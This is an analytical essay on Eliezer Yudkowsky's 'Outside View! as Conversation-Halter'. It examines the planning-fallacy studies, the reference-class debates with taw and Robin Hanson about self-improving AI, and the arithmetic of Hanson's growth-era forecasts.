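# Yudkowsky's "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter": the argument, its examples and its reception

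## The argument of the post and the homework experiments it starts from

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* is an essay about forecasting by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted on 24 February 2010 on LessWrong, a group blog about how to think more accurately. Psychologists had found that people often misjudge how long their work will take when they think through their plans, and would do better to check how long similar work took them before. Some bloggers had begun to apply that finding to much larger questions, including whether artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted the finding for homework and Christmas shopping, but denied that it gives anyone a reason to stop arguing about AI that improves its own design.

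### Inside view, outside view and the planning fallacy

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. In 1993 he and Dan Lovallo wrote about two ways of making a forecast, and Friesdorf (2020) summarises the difference in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*. Forecasters who take the inside view reason about the details and causes of the case at hand. Those who take the outside view predict from the recorded outcomes of a class of similar past cases, called the reference class.

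Kahneman illustrated this with a story in a 2023 interview, which the blog Conversable Economist excerpts. Some fifty years earlier, he had been writing a school textbook with a group at the Hebrew University, and he asked everyone to write down separately when they would hand the finished book to the ministry. All the answers fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's one curriculum expert, who had himself guessed two years a few minutes earlier, how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years.

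Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already named the error the planning fallacy in 1979. It is the tendency to expect one's own tasks to finish sooner than similar tasks have. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002), in *Inside the Planning Fallacy*, trace the idea to Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion that planners rely on their best-case plans. The error is odd because people often know their own record. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, surveyed a class of students, who reported finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they had expected.

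### What a conversation halter is

Yudkowsky had introduced the term "conversation halter" four days earlier, on 20 February, in *Conversation Halters*, for a move that tries to cut off further argument instead of answering it. He listed ten. One is the appeal to humility, in which someone asks "How can we know?" without much wanting to find out, and anyone who continues the discussion looks proud. Another is the appeal to egalitarianism, in which someone declares all opinions equally good, so that whoever keeps arguing offends the group. The list also includes treating a dictionary as the final authority and insisting on a right to define a word however one likes. Yudkowsky thought each of these was a poor argument in itself, but he wanted readers to notice that it also tries to end the discussion.

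Yudkowsky accepted that ending a discussion is right in a few cases. The evidence may be so strong that nothing further could matter, as when a series of replicated experiments directly tests the question. A claim may be wildly improbable from the start, and its advocates may have had repeated chances to support it and failed. Or people may run out of time. In each case, he wanted the speaker to state the reason plainly.

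A commenter under the February 24 post remarked that "that is a conversation-halter" is itself very often a conversation halter. The commenter has a point, though Yudkowsky went on to give his reasons at length. He needed to, because people who appeal to the outside view can cite experiments.

### The shopping and homework studies

Yudkowsky cites two of these studies. In one, researchers asked a group of people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only had to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before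 the deadline.

Yudkowsky had used both sets of figures in an earlier post, *Planning Fallacy*, where a footnote traces the shopping study to the 2002 chapter by Buehler and his co-authors. He concludes from them that the students could have asked themselves "When did I finish last time?" and then stopped thinking. But the two studies bear on different parts of that conclusion. Nobody in the shopping study, as he describes it, consulted earlier Christmases. It compares a detailed inside view with a vaguer one, and the vaguer one missed by only a day. The Japanese students had an accurate record, but they reported it alongside their forecasts instead of basing the forecasts on it.

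The 1994 paper comes closer to testing the lesson, but its results fit the lesson less neatly than the post's summary suggests. Honours students were optimistic, expecting to submit their theses in 33.9 days on average but taking 55.5. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days. When other students thought aloud while forecasting a school project, 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for getting it done and about 7% past experience.

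In the fourth of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out what date their usual habits implied and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date.

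| | Forecast only | Recalled the past | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days to finish | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days to finish | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of the error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect on students' predictions. Students who linked it to the task were no longer too optimistic overall, but their typical error stayed the same size because they were now too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic.

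The students said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial about 3.8 days before, averaged over the two deadlines. If they had copied their past record, as the post advises, their average forecast would have been about two and a half days too late. The students who simply forecast were 1.3 days too early on average. Buehler and colleagues also say that forecasts based on the record would have been far too pessimistic, even though they had asked about the right sort of past work, short assignments with specific deadlines. So the outside view, at least in its simplest form, can miss by a fair margin on homework too.

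### Student X279

Yudkowsky makes his case with an invented student, X279, and an invented file of about 160 earlier forecasts by other students. X279 planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before. X279 plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky predicts 1 day early, and offers a bet when X279 protests that this time will be different.

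There are two natural ways to get a number out of this record. One is to average the past finishes:

(1 + 1 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.3 days early.

The other is to work out how far X279 usually misses the plan, and subtract that from the new plan. The past errors are 9, 8 and 8 days, which average about 8.3:

8 − 8.3 ≈ −0.3 days, or some hours after the deadline.

The first method gives a finish about one day before the deadline, and the second gives a finish roughly on deadline day. The two estimates nearly agree, and both are far from X279's own plan.

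The two methods agree because the new plan looks like the old ones. Had X279 planned to finish only 3 days early, the average of past finishes would still be 1.3 days early, but subtracting the usual error would put the essay more than 5 days late, which few people would believe. In one of the 1994 studies, about four fifths of the students with a deadline met it. The deadline correlated strongly with when they finished (.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) but only weakly with when they predicted they would finish (.23). The past record alone doesn't show which method is better, so anyone who prefers the average on these grounds is also using some knowledge of why students finish when they do.

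Friesdorf tested the same distinction. In two studies, participants reported how late they usually finished relative to their own predictions, but knowing this did not make their next predictions less optimistic. In four more, Friesdorf had 1,425 participants use their past completion times in a structured way, which reduced the optimism in three of the four. Taking an outside view of one's own work therefore seems to help, but people need some prompting to do it.

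Yudkowsky explains why the forecast for X279 is so solid by comparing it to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. The comparison holds if the past cases resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, and if similar causes are at work in all of them. The forecaster need not know what those causes are, as long as they vary no more this time than before and nobody picked the new case by a different criterion. One commenter pointed out that the bet could break these conditions, since a student with money on an early finish has a new incentive. Even a small change like this can make the new case unlike the past ones.

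### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky doesn't number his argument. Laid out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. The homework record supports a prediction: a student will probably finish about as long before the deadline as on earlier assignments.
2. The experiments also support a licence to ignore further details. On tasks like these a forecaster can read the record and stop, because people who dwelt on the specifics made worse forecasts.
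3. Both the prediction and the licence depend on the same-barrel condition.
4. Self-improving AI fails that condition. Nobody has a stock of earlier cases, and the historical events that people offer as comparisons differ from it too much.
5. Anyone who forecasts the future of AI from a reference class therefore needs a separate argument that the class fits. Anyone who also wants to rule out reasoning about how such an AI would work needs separate evidence that this reasoning makes forecasts worse.
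6. The homework experiments provide neither, so "outside view!" is no reason to end the discussion.

Yudkowsky was arguing against a LessWrong user called taw, who had put the success rate of beliefs in a coming new world at 0%, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had extrapolated a growth forecast from earlier economic eras. He was willing to hear arguments from history, even ones he didn't find convincing. He objected mainly to the further claim that people should not adjust the resulting estimates. He preferred what he called the weak inside view, meaning causal reasoning that aims only at loose, qualitative predictions. "Some AI will eventually improve itself very fast" is a different sort of claim from "I will finish this essay 10 days early", and he thought the evidence against predictions like the one about the essay has little bearing on the claim about AI.

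One commenter called the focus on homework something of a caricature and cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't yet read Tetlock's book. He wasn't surprised that the experts did badly, given their incentives, but he would be suspicious of any model built after the events. The objection somewhat weakens step 6, which treats the homework studies as the whole case for the outside view. It mostly doesn't affect step 3, since political events of a given kind presumably recur often enough to fit a model to them.

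### Should a forecaster ever ignore evidence?

The idea that people may ignore details drew a more basic objection. One commenter wrote that an ideal reasoner would use all the available evidence and only a flawed mind could gain by leaving some out, so anyone who wants to discard evidence must show that a bias is at work. Another replied that no one can warn people against overusing a type of evidence without first singling it out. A third called the advice to stop updating on new data just plain wrong.

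Here Yudkowsky defended the outside view. He replied that he would like to agree, but that in some research people became more optimistic about their shopping as they tried to picture the details. What holds for an ideal reasoner may not hold for human beings. The commenter then suggested a compromise in which people treat their own plans as data, but give them little weight for homework and shopping, where they are bad data.

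The 1994 results suggest that the plan deserves more credit than either of them gave it. Thesis students who predicted a later finish tended to finish later, with a correlation of .77 between forecast and outcome. In the tutorial study, that correlation averaged .66 within each group and deadline, while the correlation between a student's typical past finish and the actual finish averaged only .19. The plans were consistently too optimistic, but they were a much better guide to which students would finish early than the students' own records.

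It would have been wiser to keep the plan and shift it by the usual error, as in the second calculation for X279. According to a commenter on *Planning Fallacy*, the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky's company tracked each person's estimates against the actual times and used the difference to pad that person's later estimates. This combines the inside and outside views by using the details of a task to make the estimate and the person's record to correct it.

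Thinking about details doesn't always make people more optimistic. In the experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned from the finished task back to the present predicted later and less biased completion times than people who planned forwards. Perhaps the kind of detail the Christmas shoppers pictured made them too optimistic. When students thought aloud in the 1994 study, only 3% of their thoughts were about what might go wrong.

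So Yudkowsky's answer to the commenters holds for the case he cites, but it justifies less than his account of the homework studies suggests. People should distrust a detailed picture of their own work going smoothly, and correct it against their past record if they have one. The commenter who had raised the burden of proof thought the evidence of optimism did not extend far beyond traditional forecasting, and called the question empirical. That seems right, because the shoppers were forecasting their own errands, and we can't tell from their mistakes whether someone who thinks hard about how a self-improving AI works will expect too much or too little of it.

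## Beliefs in a coming new world: how the choice of class decides the answer

Yudkowsky was answering taw's *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, posted on LessWrong on 8 January 2010. In it, taw conceded that the right reference class can be difficult to find, but thought that even then similar cases are a far more reliable guide than a guess that ignores them. The main target was belief in "the Singularity", which Yudkowsky usually took to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI's ability grows rapidly as it improves its own design. People have often believed that a new world, good or evil, was coming, and taw put the success rate of those beliefs at 0%.

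taw treated cryonics the same way. Its supporters have their bodies frozen after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Many things have promised eternal or very long life, taw wrote, and all of them have failed. Yet many LessWrong readers thought that cryonics and the Singularity were likely to succeed. taw gave them three options. They could accept very low probabilities, or find a convincing class in which such things usually succeed. Or they could describe a kind of situation where the outside view goes badly wrong and people can somehow still predict well.

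### Has a new world ever come?

A commenter called Cyan replied that a new world did come after the Industrial Revolution, and that some people had seen it was possible and worked to bring it about. taw answered that those changes had built up slowly, whereas believers in the Singularity expect a sudden new world, and that no such belief had ever been right. The distinction is reasonable, but the original class covered beliefs in any new world, and taw narrowed it only after Cyan had found one that came true.

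Another commenter, cousin_it, offered a better defence, which was that taw had asked about predictions, and it is easy to believe in penicillin after someone has invented it. A transformation that hardly anyone predicted is little evidence that people who predict transformations are reliable.

In any case, one success wouldn't change the estimate much. Suppose that people have held 200 such beliefs and all of them failed. A standard formula for estimating a probability from a record, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

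(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%.

If we add the Industrial Revolution as a success, the estimate rises to 2/203, or about 1%. But with one success in a class of only five cases, it would be 2/7, or about 29%. So the choice of class affects the estimate much more than whether taw's record is exactly zero.

Yudkowsky's first reply was a parody. He assigned all of taw's scepticism to the class "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero, and wrote "PONG". Commenters correctly objected that taw had never said this, and that someone can doubt the Singularity while expecting plenty of other changes. When a reader asked why taw's view belonged in that class, Yudkowsky said that it didn't, and that he didn't believe in this game. He wrote that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, which meets the same-barrel condition, but that for a forecast 20 years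 ahead there may be a hundred possible classes, and choosing one assumes the conclusion. He called this "more of a conversation-halter than a proven mode of thinking", so he already had the main idea of the February post.

CronoDAS remarked that not much had changed between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the beginnings of human culture. AngryParsley called this an excellent example of how the outside view can fail, since someone using it 50,000 years ago would have expected little to change. taw thought the forecast would still have been correct, because the method gives only probabilities, and after a very long record the probability of something more extreme than ever before is low.

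The 65 million years before that date contain about 1,300 periods of 50,000 years. If the next period is like the others, the chance that it will bring more change than any of them is about 1 in 1,300. It brought farming, cities and computers. taw is right that a good bet can lose, but an observer at the time might have noticed a species that taught its young new techniques, which hardly any of the earlier periods had contained. Someone who relied only on the record would not have taken that into account.

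### Where ignoring the details did well

Yudkowsky had asked how often anyone successfully predicts 20 years ahead by picking a class and refusing to discuss details. Larks answered with examples. People feared, with details to support the fear, that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, but anyone who looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have expected the economy to keep growing at 2–3% a year, and it did. After some elections, commentators announce that the winners will hold power permanently, and the other party recovers. Each recession looks like the end of capitalism to people entering it, but forecasts based on earlier recessions are more moderate and turn out better.

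Yudkowsky granted that these were good examples, but said they might be cherry-picked, since in all of them things turned out the same way as last time. He listed cases that turned out differently, including powered flight, nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet. He thought that people who had reasoned about the details, such as the physicist Leo Szilard on nuclear weapons, did better in these cases than anyone using the outside view. His own list might be cherry-picked too, because we remember the visionaries who were right.

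Larks replied that none of those inventions had changed the long-run trends. But Larks's class starts in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way. A forecaster in 1700 who used the same method would have expected the much slower growth of earlier centuries to continue. Larks admitted that the Industrial Revolution might be a better counterexample, "but that's hardly one event".

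taw's own example was the fall of the Soviet Union, which many people later called inevitable though, according to taw, nobody had really predicted it. MatthewB objected that everyone they knew in the intelligence services in the late 1980s had given it ten years at most. Hanson asked whether any document recorded this. MatthewB made enquiries and came back with many anecdotes but only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them partly after the fact. This supports taw's suspicion of insiders, or at least of what insiders remember having thought.

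Yudkowsky also argued that people can tell a flying machine from a perpetual motion machine without hindsight. CronoDAS agreed, since birds make it obvious that heavy things can fly, but replied that the world has far more cranks than Wright brothers and that it is easy to invent a good-sounding argument for almost anything. The birds example shows that some knowledge about how things work is reliable and easy to get, even for non-experts, but it is unclear how much knowledge of that kind anyone has about self-improving AI.

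### Reference class tennis

The argument about cryonics shows how these disputes usually go. Roko suggested that forecasting from a class works because things that share visible features also tend to share the hidden features that determine what happens. Cryonics resembles religion in promising a very long life, but it resembles a heart transplant in relying on a scientific theory. RolfAndreassen proposed a class of technologies that rescue people from what used to count as irreversible death, such as heart transplants and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but then pointed out that all the examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone else brought up people who survive drowning in icy water. By then the commenters were discussing how brains survive, which is the kind of detail that taw had wanted to leave out.

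Another commenter, michaelsullivan, pointed out that taw's way of choosing classes would rule out every new technology, because until an invention works, the class of earlier attempts is either empty or contains only failures.

Yudkowsky calls this sort of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. He was using the phrase by November 2009, in a comment on an earlier post by taw. He suspected that people start from an intuition, then point to similar-looking cases when they have to explain it to others. He preferred to examine the internal details of the thing itself.

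taw had acknowledged this problem in that earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), using climate scientists as an example. If we class them with mainstream science, they are very probably right. If we class them with "highly politicized science", taw thought they were far more likely to be completely wrong, and if we class them with scientific prophets of doom, almost certainly wrong. taw saw no clear rule for choosing a class, and wrote that with enough thought one could find a class for any conclusion. The problem goes away only if people agree on the class in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public projects.

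Commenters also disputed the track records taw had given these classes. One asked when the scientific literature had ever agreed that overpopulation would be catastrophic. Stuart_Armstrong noted that taw had left out vaccines and evolution, which are also politicised subjects.

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of the difficulty, that a single event may belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". In the November thread, cousin_it passed on a remedy from an encyclopedia of philosophy, which is to use only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. This helps when many cases remain, but few sciences are mainstream, politicised and full of predictions of doom, and those few may not have a settled record yet.

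After admitting all this, taw still maintained that a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect. Hanson was also sceptical of Yudkowsky's weak inside view, but he wanted data of a kind that nobody in the thread had. He proposed collecting a history of disputed topics, noting what each style of reasoning had suggested, and checking who had turned out to be right.

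Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* gives three rival reference classes for self-improving AI. If one AI improves itself very quickly, as he expected, people will say it was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy accelerates instead, as Hanson expected, they will say it was like agriculture. If nothing happens, as taw seemed to expect, they will say it was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Whichever class fits the outcome will look like the obvious choice afterwards, but that doesn't help anyone choose between them now.

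Students hand in essays again and again, so people have had many chances to check whether a student's last few essays are a good guide to the next, even if no one can be certain in a given case until that essay is in. No one has been able to check whether the origin of life is a good guide to anything. Yudkowsky's own class has only two members, the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, and he offered it only as what he would say if he were to play the game of choosing classes.

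### Death, sleep and a candle

Yudkowsky had worked out much of this in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue from 2008 that the February post follows up. His character Plato repeats an argument from the real Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death, and our souls must exist in Hades. When his opponent Phaecrinon says that death and sleep are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light itself again the next day, but Plato finds it self-evident that life is like sleep.

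Both comparisons are superficial analogies. Someone notices that two things look alike in some respect and concludes that they will behave alike, without knowing whether they work in the same way. We can't tell from the likeness alone whether to prefer the comparison with sleep or the one with the candle. Phaecrinon thinks that two people who argue about what happens inside a dying body can at least test their claims.

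Phaecrinon then divides problems into three domains. In engineering, people may understand every part of a machine that nobody has built before. The inside view works better here, and we can tell because engineers routinely predict results with great precision. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will land on the Moon, so the people who first landed there must have known in advance which ones would. With tasks that people have done many times, such as writing textbooks, nobody can calculate the details and most people are too optimistic, so the outside view works better. With new or poorly understood processes, people can't agree on what resembles what. There may be no good forecast, and Phaecrinon would draw a tentative conclusion from the inside view only when the support for that conclusion is extremely lopsided.

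Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never said an outside view always wins. He agreed that outside views become less useful as uncertainty grows, but said that inside views do too, because someone who models a process must also decide which few factors to include and what values they might take. This is a good reply, because it gives Phaecrinon a reason to distrust both methods for new processes but little reason to prefer his own. Plato makes a similar point in the last lines of the dialogue, suggesting that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view, and Yudkowsky gives Phaecrinon no answer.

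Yudkowsky's own record with superficial analogies is mixed. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, also from 2008, he wrote that expecting a neural network to think because it resembles a brain was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. A later commenter said this "has aged poorly". Neural networks are now the basis of the most capable AI systems. Their resemblance to the brain didn't explain how to build them, but people who took it as a hint about where to look did better than those who dismissed it.

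### Can every manager plead a special case?

Plato's main objection is that anyone can use Phaecrinon's rule to avoid an unwelcome prediction. If Phaecrinon may say that death is too different from sleep, a software manager may say that his project is as different from other software projects as a cat is from a human, or compare it only with projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon replies only that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it.

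The same-barrel condition gives a better answer. Under it, a new case counts as an exception only if it differs from the past ones more than they differ from one another. A manager who boasts of better programmers fails this test, because earlier projects also had programmers of varying quality, and their managers presumably boasted too. But no past case involved a machine that redesigns itself, so someone who makes an exception for AI is not simply repeating the manager's excuse.

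But a determined manager can always find something new about a project, such as a programming language that nobody has used before. To reject that excuse, we have to judge that a new language probably won't make the project finish on time, which requires some idea of what delays projects. Hanson makes a related point in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* with a hammer and a mask, which may have similar colours and textures. That similarity matters if you want to hang them on a wall, but not if you have to carry them. Which differences count depends on the question, so the condition can't be applied without some inside view. A software firm can limit the excuses by following taw's advice from 2009 and fixing the class before anyone sees the forecast. It is too late to do that for AI, because everyone can already see which answer each class will give.

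taw could also turn the objection against Yudkowsky, because people who expected a new world in the past had their own reasons for thinking that this time was different. taw was counting beliefs, and much the same hopes and fears may have produced them in every age. As a barrel of beliefs, then, the class holds together fairly well, and it is a good reason for suspicion when a group of people gets excited about a coming new world. It is much weaker evidence about whether a program can improve its own design. If someone has an argument about that, the failures of earlier prophets don't show where the argument goes wrong.

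One commenter under the January post suggested a fairer reference class. The commenter argued that outside views are mainly useful for showing that people with inside views are overconfident, so the class should contain only beliefs that came with a substantial inside view. The commenter therefore rejected the classes about eternal life and omnipotent beings, but accepted a class taw had mentioned, predictions based on far-off technology. taw had called their success rate "ridiculously tiny", though perhaps not zero, without giving a count.

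## Hanson's growth eras: whether a historical trend is a reason to stop arguing

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about outside views in October 2005, in a mailing list discussion of Kahneman and Lovallo's paper. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky said that an outside view needs cases that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. He thought that no past events were similar enough to AI to provide an outside view of when it would arrive.

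Hanson had suggested a class anyway, made up of events whose predictors said that nothing else resembled them. Someone could then count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. In Kahneman's story about writing a textbook, the right comparison was obviously other curriculum teams. Yudkowsky argued that when people have to invent a class, they already have an answer in mind, which influences the cases they remember. He refused to define an "obvious" class, because any list of criteria would only give people more to argue about.

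Hanson (2005) replied under the same heading two and a half hours later. He wrote that the paper set no such strict requirement, and that it warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they could learn from similar ones. He thought the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. As evidence he mentioned simple linear models, formulas that add up a few factors and often beat expert intuition.

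By 2010 Yudkowsky had relaxed his standard slightly. The same-barrel condition does not require strict independence, and people who disagree about which reference class is obvious can check whether it is met. Hanson had by then made a forecast to which this disagreement applied.

### The forecast and its arithmetic

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008) described history as long stretches of steady growth, broken by rare and sudden shifts to much faster growth. Hanson called these shifts "singularities" and thought another was likely within a century. Yudkowsky's post quotes the doubling times for each era, and the other two columns below follow from them.

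| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Next doubling time if the same speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | | |
| Human hunters | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times | 37 days |
| Farmers | Economic output | 860 years | 267 times | 21 days |
| Industry | Economic output | 15 years | 57 times | 96 days |

To get the last column, we divide the current doubling time by each past speed-up. For the shift to farming, that is

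15 years / 267 ≈ 0.056 years ≈ 21 days.

So the figures in Yudkowsky's post imply that the economy's next doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. But the post gives Hanson's forecast as "1-2 weeks", and Hanson gives it as a week to a month in his own post.

The explanation is in Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. Hanson fitted two different curves to estimates of world output over two million years. For the first, he simply added up four exponential curves, and the post takes its doubling times from this version. For the second, he combined the output of an old economy, x, and a new one, y, as

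(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a small value of a means a slow changeover. With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. On the second version, the shift from farming to industry was still going on in 2000, so the 15-year doubling time reflects a mixture of old and new growth. Industry's own doubling time comes out at 6.3 years. Starting from there, the three past speed-ups give 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, this became a doubling "every week or two". Yudkowsky had therefore put the doubling times from one curve next to the forecast from the other.

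Hanson may have mixed them up too. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. His range is roughly right for a starting doubling time of six years, a figure the article doesn't mention.

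An economy that doubles every three months would be nearly as astonishing as one that doubles every week, so the slip hardly affects Hanson's point. The choice of curve matters more, because the first curve splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps, with a 58-year doubling time in between. If the next speed-up were like one of those steps, the doubling time would be one year or four years. When Hanson first announced the model, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years.

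Four years is about 160 times as long as 1.3 weeks, so the uncertainty is as large as one of the historical jumps. The data hardly narrow it, because the two curves fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. Hanson also refitted both curves using only data up to 1900. Actual growth over the following century was 37-fold, while the first curve predicted 35-fold and the second, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold.

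Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a third curve. He also took what he called an outside view of economic history, but modelled it as one continuous acceleration in which a larger economy grows faster. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. If that continued, output would become infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman doesn't take infinity literally, but he thinks the result might point in the right direction. He set out to challenge a modest inside view, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. An outside view can therefore imply far more dramatic change than the inside view it is meant to correct, and anyone who appeals to history still has to specify which curve they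 are extrapolating.

Hanson's data also fit the same-barrel condition poorly. He has three jumps, and the first compares brain growth with population growth, which he admits are not directly comparable. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, accepts his forecast as a reasonable best guess but finds no very strong reason to expect growth eras to follow any particular pattern.

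In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson tried to check the pattern against the past. He wrote that his model predicts a gradual build-up to farming, and reported excavations in Jordan that suggest farming villages had early roots. He also called the data on the early eras "pretty poor". Even if he is right about how farming began, that is only slight evidence that another transition is coming, or that it would be as large as the earlier ones.

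### Moore's law and the weak inside view

Yudkowsky explained his objection in November 2008, during a debate with Hanson later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He asked why the earlier transitions had occurred and whether the same causes were still operating. If someone answered that they didn't know and were just extending the trend, Yudkowsky would find that interesting, but he wouldn't be surprised if the trend stopped. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, without requiring a big change in how the housing market works.

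His main example was Moore's law, the trend for computing power at a given price to double every couple of years. He wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended it from 2008 to 2015, since human engineers would still be designing the chips. But some people extended it well past the point where machines would be vastly more intelligent than humans. Human thought was one of the main causes of the trend, and all the data came from a period when human brains ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds that think a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up.

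Here Yudkowsky is using his weak inside view. He didn't predict how much faster progress would become or whether it would still be exponential, and he accepted that computing might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and then stop. He trusted such reasoning over a trend only when it went deeper into the causes and the support strongly favored one side.

One objection to Yudkowsky's example is that research can become harder as people use up the easy ideas. Roodman mentions evidence that the returns to research have been falling for a century. But the remaining problems would have to become enormously harder, and quickly, to cancel out engineers who think a million times faster. I don't think falling returns are enough to keep the trend unchanged, so the example supports Yudkowsky's argument.

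But it is an argument for faster progress, which Hanson also expected. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single project would get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson put the chance that one hand-built AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. In his June post, Hanson had argued that early adopters gained a smaller lead with each transition, partly because people had become better at sharing information. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

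In the February post, Yudkowsky's example of a weak inside view is that some AI will eventually improve itself locally, within one project. The Moore's law example has no bearing on this, so he needs a separate argument for why others couldn't copy the leader. A commenter under Hanson's June post suggested that farming and industrial techniques are hard to keep secret, while a company can keep its code on its own server. That is a causal argument about the point in dispute, but it doesn't strongly favor his claim by itself, since people also leak and rediscover ideas.

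Besides citing the trend, Hanson explained how such growth could be possible. He wrote in the 2004 essay that it was hard to take the forecast seriously without at least some account of this. He argued that about 70% of world income pays for human labour, and that the supply of people grows slowly. If machines could do almost everything people do, factories could produce new workers as fast as the economy needed them.

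### Did Hanson try to end the discussion?

Yudkowsky objected to the end of Hanson's June 2008 post. Hanson wrote that people keep taking inside views, even after hearing that outside views work better, because inside views let them show off their knowledge and abilities. They usually say their case is exceptional, as people did during the dotcom boom. He expected similar "excuses" about the next singularity, and finished, "Let's keep an open mind, but a wary open mind."

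In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky took this to mean that we should accept Hanson's estimate without adjusting it. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, because he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had kept discussing them long after the June post. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually doesn't try to halt discussion, but maintained that the June post did, and that taw had done so more blatantly.

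Hanson's other statements support him, because someone who thinks his forecast might well fail has little reason to forbid other arguments. When Yudkowsky asked during the 2008 debate how surprised he would be if the series of growth eras didn't continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. He also listed, among the things they seemed to agree on, that long-term trends are suggestive "but not strongly so". In the abstract of a later version of his growth paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era.

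Another commenter distinguished trying to halt a conversation from predicting that a certain kind of evidence will probably be weak. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's abstractions were poorly grounded, so he didn't expect arguments built on them to change his mind much. He was still willing to hear them, and had told Yudkowsky which arguments were most likely to sway him.

That seems to clear Hanson of halting the debate, but he was wrong to call the objections excuses before he had heard them and to suggest that people make them out of vanity. Someone with a good reason to think AI is different would at first sound just like someone with a bad one. Hanson explained that he had meant too much reliance on the inside view, not too much exploration of it. Yudkowsky answered that letting people explore an argument is not much better if they lose prestige by relying on it. The commenter pointed out that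 calling any evidence poor somewhat threatens the status of the person who offered it. This is true, but Hanson could have called the evidence poor without guessing at anyone's motives.

The two then came closer to agreement. Hanson described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, where outside views use abstractions based on surface features that are widely known to be useful, and inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He proposed comparing how reliable different abstractions had been, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky accepted this but didn't see how the discussion should continue once someone has said that their abstractions are closer to the surface. He suggested listing the past events without labels and asking how much one could infer from them about the new one. He thought the inference from agriculture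 to self-improving AI sounds weak when put that way.

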